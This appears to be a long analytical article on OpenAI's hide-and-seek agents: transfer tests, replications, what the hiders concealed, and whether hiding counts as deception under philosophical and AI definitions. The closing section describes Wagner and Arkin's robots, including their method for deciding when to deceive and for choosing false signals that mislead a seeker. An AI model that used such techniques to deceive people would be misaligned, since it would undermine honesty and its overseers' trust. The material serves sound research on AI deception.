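| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
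| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with three long boxes and five square ones | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

In the object counting test, unlike the others, the agent could not move and the researchers froze its policy. They trained only a small added network to read the answer from the agent's memory, so the test measured what the memory already contained.

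Hide-and-seek therefore helped only slightly, and on only three of the five tests. The most telling failure was in shelter construction, where the agents gained nothing from having built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. The test differs from the game in that the agent works alone, there is no seeker, and the shelter has to surround a cylinder instead of the builder. The agent is penalized for each of 100 rays from the edge of the room that reaches the cylinder. But an agent that had really learned how to enclose a space with boxes could be expected to adapt to these changes faster than a beginner.

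Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, agents from each stage did better than those from the stage before, and agents from the last stage scored 20% higher than those from the first. The two construction tests showed no such trend. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as those that had been through every later strategy. Agents from the first stage were far better at object counting than all the others, and the ability disappeared as training went on.

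The researchers explain the mixed test results by saying that the agents' skills are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". They distinguish features, such as a useful way of representing where the boxes and walls are, from skills, such as building. They suggest that the agents reused features on the three successful tests, but would have had to reuse skills to do better on the other two. Reusing skills is much harder if the network has learned to build only as part of playing hide-and-seek. For example, a hider's building routine may be tied to the countdown of the preparation phase or to the presence of other agents. This is a conjecture, since nobody looked inside the networks to check it.

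The tests bear on an objection that Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, raised in Quanta Magazine. He asked whether work like this is meant to imitate evolution's ability to fit agents to one particular niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems on the spot, including unfamiliar ones. The results fit the first description much better, since the agents became very good at hide-and-seek but little of that skill transferred to the tests.

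The agents could handle somewhat larger versions of their own game. With four to six hiders, three or four ramps, or more than nine boxes, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, without further training. But these were still games of hide-and-seek with more of the same objects. The five tests couldn't have settled the second half of Toussaint's question even if the agents had done well, because they received new training on each test and so did not have to solve anything on the spot.

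Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was not clear their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. He and his colleagues also accept that the environment limits what agents can discover, and they expect no strategies beyond the six unless someone extends it. Their case for open-ended learning therefore depends on what richer environments might produce. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the experiment and doubted that it should surprise anyone after the successes of self-play in Dota and StarCraft. The ablations partly support his view, since the strategies depended heavily on batch size and a well-informed value function, both of which were already familiar.

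### Later versions of the game

OpenAI published the code for its environments but trained the agents on its own large-scale system. In May 2024, a user opened an issue in the *multi-agent-emergence-environments* repository asking whether anyone could reproduce the training. One question is weak evidence that the experiment is hard to repeat, and the SRL team had reported reproducing it the year before with its own large-scale software. Cost was an obstacle for smaller groups.

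In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) reduced the computing time needed. They rewrote hide-and-seek for Madrona, a game engine they built to run thousands of simulated worlds at once on a single graphics card. Their version simulates 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's published code on a 32-thread processor. Madrona's project page lists this version among its example environments.

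Shacklett and colleagues estimated that agents would take 115 billion steps to go through all the stages, and that one graphics card could run these in about a day and a half, including training. They did not show agents going through the stages. At 240 steps per game, 115 billion steps is 479 million games, close to the press figures for surf defence. The researchers also estimated that shelters and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days on OpenAI's code. These two figures seem to cover simulation only. Ramp use takes about 100 million games, or 24 billion steps, which is 3.5 hours at 1.9 million steps per second. Simulation made up only 54% of the running time in their early training experiments, so six or seven hours would be more realistic, which is still little computing for a result that once required a large cluster.

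Kamal and colleagues, whose agents can fly, describe their work as a replication and report two of OpenAI's strategies: running and chasing, and shelter building. Their hiders learned to block doors and windows with movable objects, but they were rewarded for closing an opening and trained on four levels of increasing difficulty. Without the levels, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. A strategy that designers reward directly is not emergent in OpenAI's sense, so the result supports the undisputed claim that agents can learn to build shelters, but not that they will do so when hiding is all that is rewarded.

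Kamal and colleagues also count ramp use as reproduced, although their arena has no ramps, because their seekers flew up and in through the windows. Flying does get a seeker into the shelter, but it doesn't involve moving an object to make a new route, which is what made ramp use interesting.

They claim to have been faster than OpenAI, comparing their 2.3 million steps for shelter building with "25 million steps" in the original. Baker and colleagues actually reported 25 million games, which is 6 billion steps, so the gap is far larger than claimed. The gap is weak evidence of greater efficiency, though, because the extra reward and the staged levels made their learning problem much easier.

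The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026) from researchers at MirroS, uses a pretrained AI model that already knows a great deal before it plays. One hider prepares the scene, then hands over to one seeker. The agents see the arena as first-person video rather than lists of coordinates, and they act by writing short Python programs. Training leaves the model itself unchanged, but after each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and writes down lessons for the next round.

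The hiders blocked an entrance with a panel by round 4, within 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. The MirroS team reports no milestones beyond ramp use, such as ramp defence or box surfing.

In its abstract, *AgentGarten* contrasts a handful of rounds with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needs, but the paper warns against reading the figures as a ratio of efficiency. OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to discover that objects can block a view. A pretrained model has already processed text about forts, ramps and hide-and-seek, and quite possibly about OpenAI's experiment, so it had to learn how to carry out a familiar idea with an unfamiliar body. *AgentGarten* therefore does not test whether competition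 alone can produce these strategies.

The MirroS result is more relevant to Toussaint's question because the seeker that moved its ramp closer corrected a mistake within a game, without millions of further attempts. The MirroS team also used the method in four unrelated environments. Over four rounds, two agents driving cars across a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds, and a pair of herding dogs went from penning three of four sheep to penning all four. Each round in these environments was only one game, so some of the improvement could be luck. But a single pretrained model could at least attempt all of these tasks, whereas OpenAI's hiders, after hundreds of millions of games, had no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder.

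## What the hiders concealed: visual contact, location or plans

In ordinary hide-and-seek, a seeker who learns where someone is hiding can walk over and look. Staying out of sight and keeping one's whereabouts secret therefore amount to much the same thing. They come apart in OpenAI's version because the hiders can build a shelter that a seeker may find but cannot see into. A hider could in principle keep any of these from a seeker:

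- visual contact, meaning whether the seeker has the hider in view at this moment
- location, meaning where the hider is, in view or not
- plans, meaning what the hider is going to do next.

Only visual contact affects the reward. The hiders score whenever no seeker sees them, whatever other information the seekers have. They lose the point if a hider is in a seeker's view, even if the seeker's network doesn't use that information. A hider detected only by a seeker's range sensors probably still counts as hidden.

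### Measuring what a seeker doesn't know

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. If a shelter could be in any of *n* places, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

When all places are equally likely, this reduces to log<sub>2</sub> *n*. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question settles when both answers are equally likely.

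Suppose the hiders have sealed themselves into one of four corners, each equally likely. A seeker that did not see them build has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, which two yes-or-no questions would resolve, such as whether the shelter is on the north side and whether it is on the east side. A seeker that watched them build and remembers the corner has 0 bits, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's seekers could watch during the preparation phase. A seeker that only glimpsed a hider heading north-east might give that corner a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, which leaves about 1.36 bits.

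Against each of the three seekers, the hiders earn +1 per step, or +144 for the game. If the uninformed seeker checks the corners one by one and finds the first one empty, its uncertainty falls from 2 bits to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. Its uncertainty reaches 0 when it finds the shelter, but the hiders' reward stays the same throughout.

The seekers' 2 bits of uncertainty about the shelter also don't help the hiders if a seeker can see a teammate outside it, because the team shares its reward.

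These figures describe what an ideal observer could infer from what a seeker has seen. Nobody has measured how much of that information the seekers' networks keep.

The reward doesn't depend on plans, and the hiders had little reason to conceal them. Seekers can benefit from knowing a plan only if they can act on it, and they cannot move while the hiders do most of their building. By the time the seekers can interfere, hiders in a finished shelter only have to stay there. Baker and colleagues describe hiders dragging ramps and boxes across the arena, but they don't describe any hider delaying or disguising its work. A hider using a box as a moving shield is a possible exception, since a seeker that anticipates which way the hider will turn can get round the box sooner. The hider's policy draws each action at random from a set of probabilities, though, which makes its turns somewhat harder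 to anticipate.

It is also unclear whether the hiders have plans. The policy chooses one action at a time. Its memory could carry something like an intention from one step to the next, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether it does.

### Known shelters, glass, curtains and trapped seekers

The smaller arena came close to having a shelter whose location everyone knew, because its only room is always in the same corner. Once the hiders have learned to seal the doors, a seeker trained there can tell where they are without searching. The hiders still learned to build a shelter, and the first four strategies appeared in the same order as in the main arena, so none of these strategies required the hiders' location to be secret.

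The version of the game with food in the middle of the arena supports the same conclusion. The hiders built their shelter around the food, even though Baker and colleagues let the seekers observe the pellets whenever they were in view, so a seeker could have learned to go straight to the middle. The hiders had a strong incentive to accept this risk, since five pellets could add up to +5 per step to the usual +1. Their choice shows that they could stay hidden in a predictable place, but not that an unpredictable one would have been no use to them.

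OpenAI's game rewards hiders for blocking the seekers' view. A glass shelter would keep the seekers out, but the hiders would still lose a point at every step in which a seeker looked their way. The same shelter would work well in a game about capture. *Visual Hide and Seek*, a separate project, rewards a hider for surviving and penalises it for being caught. Its agents also learn to put obstacles between themselves and their pursuer, but only as a means of avoiding capture.

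In OpenAI's arena, a seeker too wide to fit through a gap between two boxes may still see through it, so the hiders need to do more than place the boxes close enough together to keep seekers out.

A curtain, by contrast, blocks sight but not movement. If a seeker knows where the curtain is, reaches it in 20 steps, goes through and keeps the hiders in view from then on, each hider ends with 20 − 124 = −104. A seeker that has to search for the curtain takes longer, so keeping its location secret helps the hiders, unlike with a sealed shelter.

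Spiders provide real examples of both kinds of barrier. Cloudsley-Thompson (1995), in *A review of the anti-predator devices of spiders*, describes a wolf spider, *Arctosa perita*, that draws a curtain of silk across the entrance to its burrow. The curtain hides the burrow from people but doesn't protect the spider from wasps that hunt spiders. A trapdoor spider, *Cyclocosmia truncata*, retreats head first down its narrowing burrow until the armoured end of its abdomen plugs the hole. An attacker that finds the burrow can see the armour but can't pull the spider out undamaged. This defence would fail under OpenAI's scoring, because part of the spider remains in view.

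In the last case, the hiders enclose the seekers instead of themselves. The hiders did wall the seekers into a corner in one of the food games, but the score in that game did not depend on sight. If they did the same in the main game and the trap held, they would earn +1 per step while moving about freely in the open, because the walls would block the seekers' line of sight. The seekers might know exactly where the hiders were when the last box went into place, and would then become less certain as the hiders moved around, but the score would stay the same.

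### Why a lasting block on sight must also stop movement

The curtain fails because a seeker can walk to a place from which there is nothing in the way. To put this more exactly, let *R* be the set of all points that a seeker can reach, including points above the floor. Let *V* be the set of all points with an unobstructed line to at least one hider. If the hiders stay where they are and the seekers have time to look everywhere, the hiders remain unseen only if *R* and *V* have no point in common:

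*R* ∩ *V* = ∅.

The space right beside a hider is always in *V*, so a seeker that can get there will see the hider once it turns toward the hider. Whatever separates the hiders from the seekers therefore has to block movement as well as sight.

The space above the roofless shelter is also part of *V*. Ramp use and box surfing both work by adding some of that space to *R*, without making a hole in the shelter.

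A barrier that doesn't stop movement can still conceal the hiders for a while, because a game has only 144 scoring steps and a slow seeker may not reach every corner in that time. The condition also assumes that the hiders stand still, but a hider with a moving shield changes *V* continually.

The boxes and walls in OpenAI's simulator are solid and opaque, so the same object could block both the seekers' movement and their view. Someone watching a hider push a box into a doorway can't tell from this alone whether it learned to keep the seekers out or to block their view. The reward favours blocking their view, but in this arena the hiders could rarely do that for long without also keeping the seekers out.

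### Which strategies hide anything

The hiders' strategies differ in whether they put something between the two teams or merely take away something that the seekers could use.

| Hiders' strategy | Blocks sight of the hiders? | Keeps seekers out? | Removes a tool from use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running behind a wall | From some directions | No | No |
| Moving shield | From one side | No | Only while the hider holds the box |
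| Shelter | Yes, except from above | Yes, except from above | Yes, the boxes in its walls |
| Locking ramps at the edge | No | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Locking unused boxes | No | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Pulling a ramp into the shelter | No, but hides the ramp | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Trapping seekers (food game) | Yes, if the trap is closed | Yes, by keeping them in | Yes, the boxes in the trap |

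Locking a ramp or an unused box conceals nothing, because any seeker that looks at the object still receives its position. If anything, a row of ramps at the edge of the arena is a sign that the hiders have been there. Locking the shelter's own boxes does help conceal the hiders, because it keeps the seekers from moving them and opening a line of sight.

Seekers can neither reach nor see a ramp inside the shelter. They no longer receive its position and may waste time looking for it, but the hiders benefit almost entirely because the seekers can't reach it. In the smaller arena, which has a single ramp, a seeker that remembered seeing the hiders take it inside would be no better off than one that didn't.

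Of the hiders' three main strategies, only building a shelter hides them. The other two, ramp defence and surf defence, protect the shelter by limiting what the seekers can do.

### Cover and concealment

Soldiers have long distinguished concealment from cover. The US Department of the Army's *Operational Terms*, the official dictionary of army doctrine, defines concealment as "protection from observation or surveillance" and cover as "protection from the effects of fires", that is, of weapons. A bush can hide a soldier but won't stop a bullet, while bulletproof glass provides cover without concealment.

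This definition requires only protection from observation, so the hiders' shelter provides concealment even when the seekers know where it is. Similarly, troops in a bunker marked on the enemy's map still have concealment if nobody can see inside.

Cover has no exact counterpart in the game, because nobody shoots. Calling the shelter's solid walls cover because they keep seekers out would stretch the term. They better fit what the Department of the Army calls countermobility, the use of obstacles to deny an enemy freedom of movement. Locking the ramps has a similar purpose, although it removes a route instead of adding an obstacle to one.

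The dictionary also covers the protection of plans. It defines a code word, in one sense, as a word with a classified meaning, assigned to safeguard intentions and information about a classified operation. Armies need this protection because, unlike the hiders, they prepare while the enemy can react.

### Refuges and camouflage

Zoologists make a different distinction, between an animal that is out of view and one that is in view but hard to notice. In *Animal camouflage*, Stevens and Merilaita use the term crypsis for features that make an animal in plain sight less likely to be detected, such as a moth's resemblance to bark. They write that hiding behind an object "does not constitute crypsis", because the observer has no chance of detecting the animal. They count both crypsis and masquerade as forms of camouflage. In masquerade, an observer may notice the animal but mistakes it for something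 else, such as a leaf or a stick.

Living in a refuge is called anachoresis, from a Greek word for someone who has withdrawn from the world. Cloudsley-Thompson takes the term from the zoologist Malcolm Edmunds and lists it separately from crypsis among the defences of spiders. Pekár (2024), in *Datasets of traits of zodariid spiders*, still uses the term, and records anachoresis and the imitation of a more dangerous animal as the two main primary defences in a family of mostly ground-dwelling spiders. Primary defences operate whether or not a predator is nearby, as does a shelter that the hiders finish before any seeker can move.

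A shelter gives hiders refuge rather than camouflage, which couldn't work in this game. Camouflage helps when a seeker can have something in view without noticing it. The simulator gives a seeker the exact position of every agent in its view, and the score doesn't depend on whether the seeker notices, so a hider would gain nothing by looking just like a box.

*The key role of behaviour in animal camouflage* (Stevens and Ruxton, 2018) describes behaviour that is closer to building. Some animals improve their camouflage by changing their surroundings, such as Kittlitz's plovers, which alter their nesting environment to hide or camouflage their eggs. The hiders also rearrange their surroundings to avoid being seen, but they don't need to blend in when they are behind locked boxes. In these cases the animal uses materials to make itself, its nest or its eggs blend in, and a predator that already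 knows the spot can still take the eggs.

The location of a real refuge is often secret. Cloudsley-Thompson reports that some large tropical spiders live in hollow trees and cover the opening with a web that by day looks like any other pale patch on the bark. Camouflaging the refuge makes sense for an animal whose enemies might break in if they found the entrance.

### The case that hiders also concealed their location

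The same reasoning gives the best argument that location mattered in OpenAI's game. For much of the training, the seekers could break into the hiders' shelter, but the hiders scored while the seekers were still looking for it.

In the earlier ramp-use example, the seekers needed 60 steps to get over the wall, which left each hider with −24. Suppose instead that the seekers don't know which of four corners holds the shelter and lose 15 steps at each wrong corner they try. They are equally likely to visit none, one, two or three wrong corners, so they visit 1.5 on average and lose 22.5 steps. The hiders are then out of view for an average of 82.5 steps and in view for 61.5, which raises each hider's average score from −24 to +21.

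Seekers had to search because the layout changed from game to game and they received no data about a hider behind a wall. In their descriptions of individual games, Baker and colleagues write that seekers "chase and search for hiders". They also state that hiders in the main game built their shelters where they had the best chance of staying hidden. Training could therefore have rewarded hiders for choosing hard-to-find places, even though location was not part of the scoring rule.

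Some animals do something similar when they have no barrier to rely on. *Catch me if you can*, a study of black-striped mice, describes mice that dodge a pursuer in a dark chamber by waiting to one side of the tube the pursuer enters through. The researchers say the mouse is withholding information about its position. Nothing stops the pursuer from reaching the mouse, so the trick depends on the pursuer not knowing where to go. A hider running behind a wall in the first stage of training is in much the same situation.

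The evidence for shelters is weaker. A place may be good for hiding because it is hard to find, or because it is easy to defend, such as a corner with two solid walls. In the game that Baker and colleagues use to illustrate ramp defence, the hiders built at a safe distance from the ramps, which suggests that the seekers' access influenced where they built. A shelter is also conspicuous, since a seeker with a clear view across the arena can see several boxes packed together in a corner.

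If hiders benefit from secrecy, they should vary their choice of corner when the same layout recurs, because seekers can check a predictable corner first. They should choose the strongest corner every time if they only need a strong position. Baker and colleagues do not report how shelter sites varied across repeated layouts.

OpenAI's published code, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, covers the main arena, the smaller arena and the food version, and includes a tool for replaying some saved policies. A researcher could use it to test whether concealing their location helps the hiders, by retraining the agents under the same scoring rule but giving the seekers every hider's coordinates at all times. If location matters only when the seekers can reach the hiders, this change should lower the hiders' reward during running and chasing, ramp use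 and box surfing, and make little difference while their shelters hold.

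## Whether hiding from view is deception

Suppose the hiders have sealed themselves into one corner of the arena. One seeker has looked everywhere else and can tell they must be inside, while another has just started looking and is heading for the wrong corner. The hiders have kept both seekers from seeing them, but it is less clear that they have deceived either one.

On most definitions, the hiders haven't deceived the seekers, because neither seeker has come to believe anything false. On a wider definition, which counts keeping someone ignorant as deception, they have deceived both. Some definitions written for animals and machines also try to avoid intentions and beliefs, which suits this case because nobody has established that a hider has either. Until the discussion reaches those definitions, a seeker's "belief" can mean whatever its policy acts on.

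### Definitions that require a false belief

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers find this definition too broad, according to James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive people, and so would a speaker who passed on an honest mistake.

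The traditional definition of deception excludes such cases, because it requires intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt is not deception, because nobody ends up with a false belief. Deception doesn't require words, since someone can fool a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. The victim can be anything capable of having beliefs, possibly including dogs and chimpanzees.

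By the traditional definition, deceiving someone requires causing a false belief, so the hiders have deceived neither seeker. The seeker that has worked out where the hiders are has no false belief about their location. The seeker heading for the wrong corner lacks a true belief, but it is only trying places in turn, like someone who opens four drawers to find the scissors without believing that they are in the first one.

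The philosopher Thomas Carson made two changes to this definition. In one version, the deceiver doesn't have to believe that the claim is false, but must not believe that it is true. For example, someone who knows nothing about a bridge but persuades a friend that it is safe has deceived the friend if the bridge is dangerous. In the other version, causing someone to keep believing something false also counts as deception.

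Carson's second version matters more for a hider that is running away than for one in a shelter. For example, a hider might go behind the left end of a wall while a seeker watches, then move to the right end unseen. If the seeker still believes the hider is on the left, that belief is now false, and the wall keeps the seeker from finding out. The hider deceived the seeker if it moved in order to bring this about, but not if it moved only to keep the wall between them, even though the seeker is equally wrong in both cases.

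Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes deception from withholding information. According to Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, Carson also writes that one person keeps another "in the dark" about something by actively and intentionally preventing the other from learning it. Failing to tell can also count, for instance when the other person wants the information and it would be easy to give. Apart from the question of intention, active prevention describes well what hiders in a shelter do to a seeker that is still searching.

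Mahon's own definition of deception adds that the false belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver produced. Under this definition, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe there are vampires in England, but he does if he writes a book that claims to prove they exist and Ben is convinced by reading it. The hiders produce evidence when they build a shelter, but that evidence is accurate, since a ring of boxes across a corner is a good sign that hiders are behind it.

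### Whether keeping someone ignorant is enough

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published the best-known wider definition in 1977. In their account, deception includes causing a person to lose a true belief or preventing the person from acquiring one. They call this negative deception, while positive deception creates or maintains a false belief. They also include merely allowing these things to happen, and they don't require intention.

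The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates negative deception with someone who hides a section of the newspaper so that another person won't learn about a distant earthquake. That person ends up with no belief about the earthquake, true or false. A shelter likewise keeps a seeker that is still searching from learning where the hiders are. To a lesser extent, it does this even to a seeker that has located the hiders' corner, because that seeker still can't see where each hider stands inside or which way it faces. So on this definition, hiding from view is always deception.

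That result is also the main objection to the definition. Anyone who draws the curtains before going to bed prevents the neighbours from acquiring true beliefs, but few people would call this deception. Mahon objects that not knowing something, such as the capital of Estonia, is different from having a false belief about it, such as that the capital is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan themselves acknowledged that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. Aquinas thought it lawful "to hide the truth prudently".

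Their view is stronger as a claim about ethics. Mahon discusses Don Fallis, a philosopher who reserves the word "deception" for the positive kind but argues that leaving someone ignorant is arguably just as bad. In both cases, one person manipulates what another knows and, through that, what they do. If Fallis is right, "they only withheld information" would be a poor excuse if the seekers had some claim to the information, but it wouldn't follow that the hiders deceive anyone.

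### Definitions for animals and machines

Biologists need a definition of deception that covers insects, which presumably don't intend to cause false beliefs. In 1988, Bond and Robinson defined deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively*, a study of robots that deceive, adopts this definition and illustrates it with a camouflaged grasshopper. The grasshopper's colours falsely signal to a predator that only rock and moss are present. The predator infers that there is no grasshopper and does not attack.

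The hiders clearly benefit from their shelter, so whether it counts as deception depends on whether it conveys false information. The grasshopper's colouring does, because the predator mistakes the insect for part of the background. A shelter doesn't look like an empty corner, and the seeker receives the true positions of the boxes.

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition doesn't require an AI system to have literal beliefs or goals, so the hiders wouldn't need them to count as deceptive, but the seekers would still need to end up with false beliefs.

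Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a more exact definition in 2023, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the claim and it is false, and S does not believe it. Ward and colleagues define intention and belief by behaviour, so a researcher could in principle test for them.

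Under one definition, an agent's policy causes an outcome intentionally if some other policy would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed anyway. A hider in a sealed shelter scores +144, while one that stands in full view all game scores −144. If something guaranteed that no seeker ever saw the hiders, standing in the open would also score +144, and building a shelter would be pointless. By this definition, the hiders intend not to be seen, regardless of what happens inside their networks.

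The test for belief is less clear-cut. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. A seeker that guesses the hiders are in the north corner walks there much as it would if it had seen them go, and it would turn round if it saw that the corner was empty, so the test, read literally, comes close to treating a guess as a belief. An action that takes effort would separate the two better than a glance into a corner in passing. For example, a seeker that drags a ramp across the arena to an empty enclosure is acting as though the hiders were inside.

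The widest of the recent AI definitions comes from Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025). They consider a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- That action is rational given what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief is out of line with the sender's, though it does not have to be false.

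Hiding in a sealed shelter does not meet the condition about gain. Nothing the seekers do on the arena floor changes the score, so the hiders gain nothing when the seekers go to the wrong corner. While seekers can still break in, the hiders do gain from every wrong turn. Whether hiding is deception then depends on whether a seeker that is merely uncertain has a belief "out of line" with that of a hider that knows its own location. Chen, Fang and colleagues leave this open. They write elsewhere of inducing false beliefs, but also note that accounts like theirs can cover "strategic silence".

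Two papers from late 2026 include omissions but still require a false belief. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, counts framing or omission as deception only if the other party comes to believe something false as a result. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use software tools, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact and the fact matters enough that leaving it out would give the user a false understanding.

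| Definition | Is ignorance enough? | Is intention required? | Have hiders in a sealed shelter deceived the seekers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | Yes | No |
| Carson | No | Yes | No, but they keep them in the dark |
| Mahon | No | Yes | No |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bond and Robinson | No, there must be a false communication | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | No |
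| Ward and colleagues | No | Yes, as shown by behaviour | No, unless a guess counts as a belief |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | Unclear | No | No, but arguable once seekers can break in |

### The argument that hiding is deception

Counting definitions doesn't settle the matter, because the majority could be too narrow. The case for calling the hiders deceptive runs as follows:

1. If the hiders had not built the shelter, the seekers would have seen them.
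2. The hiders build it because it stops the seekers from seeing them.
3. The hiders gain from this at the seekers' expense.
4. Gaining at an opponent's expense by purposely controlling what it can find out is deception.
5. Therefore the hiders deceive the seekers.

The facts about the game are not in serious dispute. The word "because" in the second premise can simply mean that training reinforced building for its effect on the seekers' view, so the premise doesn't have to assume that hiders have minds. The argument therefore depends on the general claim about controlling information.

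Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, gives that claim its best-known support. In *Towards a General Theory of Deception* (1982), he divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false. One way of hiding the real is masking, which includes screening a thing from view. A hider behind a locked box fits that description, so it seems to be carrying out one of the two parts of deception.

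But hiding may not be deception merely because it is half of deception, just as entering a building is part of every burglary but usually isn't burglary. Whaley held that hiding always occurs with the other half, showing, because whatever hides one thing shows something else in its place. A camouflage net over a tank makes an occupied field look empty, while a shelter in OpenAI's arena shows boxes that really are there.

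Research on primates offers similar support. In the 1980s the psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected reports of deception from people who watched monkeys and apes, and sorted them by type. One of their main categories was concealment, which included hiding from view. In one report, from Hans Kummer, a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, which the leader of her group would not have tolerated. The leader could see her back but not what her hands were doing.

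The baboon is a stronger example of deception than the hiders because the leader could see her and misread what she was doing. Whiten and Byrne defined tactical deception as using a normal behaviour in such a way that another animal is likely to misinterpret it, to the user's advantage. The leader saw a female sitting by a rock, as females often do, and could easily conclude that she was resting. A seeker outside a closed shelter can't see the hiders at all, so it has no behaviour to misinterpret.

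Mahon insists that keeping a secret is not deceptive, but he writes that concealment "is best understood as a form of deception". He is discussing conversation, where people who conceal something usually do so by giving a false impression. Because the word can carry this sense, someone who reads that AI agents "learned concealment" may think they learned to mislead, when the hiders only have to get behind a box.

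### Why the argument fails

The general claim about controlling information is too broad, because it would count encryption as deception. A bank that encrypts its messages purposely controls what thieves can find out, and gains at their expense. But thieves who intercept a message know that it exists and that they can't read it, so it would be odd to call them deceived. A seeker that has located the shelter is in the same position.

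The shelter is conspicuous, so a seeker that is still searching may even learn from it where the hiders are. Any false beliefs that arise in such a game come from the seeker's bad luck or poor memory, and the hiders don't depend on them.

Another reply, that the rules of hide-and-seek invite hiding, is weak because permission alone doesn't make much difference to whether an act is deceptive. The rules of poker allow bluffing, and Park and colleagues still count a bluff as deception, since it makes an opponent misjudge the player's hand.

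The rules do matter, though, because they affect what an observer infers. Mahon quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who considers reticence honest because the conventions behind it are generally known. People don't expect strangers to tell them everything, so they draw no false conclusion from a stranger's silence. Likewise, a hide-and-seek player who sees an empty room doesn't conclude that nobody is playing. Unlike the leader of the baboons, who had no such warning, OpenAI's seekers had played hundreds of millions of games against opponents that hid, and the same network controlled both sides. Training would have penalised any tendency to treat an unseen hider as gone.

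The hiders would have a better claim to be deceivers if they gave the seekers a reason to look in the wrong place.

### Robots that laid a false trail

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built robots that did this. In their scenario, attackers overrun a military base and a valuable robot has to hide from them. In the laboratory, two small wheeled robots with webcams played hide-and-seek. The hider could go to a place on the left, in the centre or on the right. It tended to knock over some of the coloured markers along the way, which left a trail for the seeker.

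The program first decides whether to deceive, using two numbers calculated from a table of payoffs for each combination of the two robots' actions. Interdependence measures how much each side's payoff depends on what the other does. Correspondence measures how far their interests agree, from −1 for complete conflict to +1 for complete agreement. In Wagner and Arkin's examples, deception is warranted if interdependence is above 0.66 and correspondence is below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, with interdependence of 0.8 and correspondence of −0.8. A situation in which both sides do best by trusting each other has interdependence of 1.0, but its correspondence of 0.2 is too high to warrant deception.

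They also list a purely competitive situation, the type most like hide-and-seek, as warranting deception. But its interdependence is only 0.5, below their own threshold, so one of the printed numbers is presumably wrong. In a separate simulation, 19.1% of 1,000 random payoff tables met the conditions. Simulated agents that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than agents that never did, even if the deception worked only 80% of the time.

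Next, the program calculates the false payoffs it will try to make the seeker believe. Suppose the hider has chosen the left. The seeker would actually get +10 for searching there and −10 for searching the centre or the right. The program subtracts 20 from the payoff for the left and adds 20 to the other two, which gives −10, +10 and +10. A seeker that believed these numbers would avoid the left. The program then goes through the false signals it can produce, predicts how each would change the seeker's estimates, and picks one that would bring them close to the false payoffs.

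Those predictions require some knowledge of what the markers mean. The hider drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. It knocked over the blue marker on eight of its trips to the left and the red one on five. It knocked over only the red marker on every trip to the centre, and usually knocked over nothing on the way to the right. The seeker also made ten practice runs to each place, with somewhat different results.

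Suppose the seeker finds only the red marker down. To work out where the hider went, it multiplies the probabilities from its own practice runs, treating each marker as independent once the route is fixed:

- Left: 0.3 (blue stays up) × 0.1 (red falls) × 1 (green stays up) = 0.03
- Centre: 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Right: 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0

If all three places were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the centre given a fallen red marker is 0.45 / (0.03 + 0.45), or about 94%. Wagner and Arkin present this figure as the hider's prediction, but it matches the seeker's practice runs. The hider's own runs give about 85%, which still makes the centre the most likely place.

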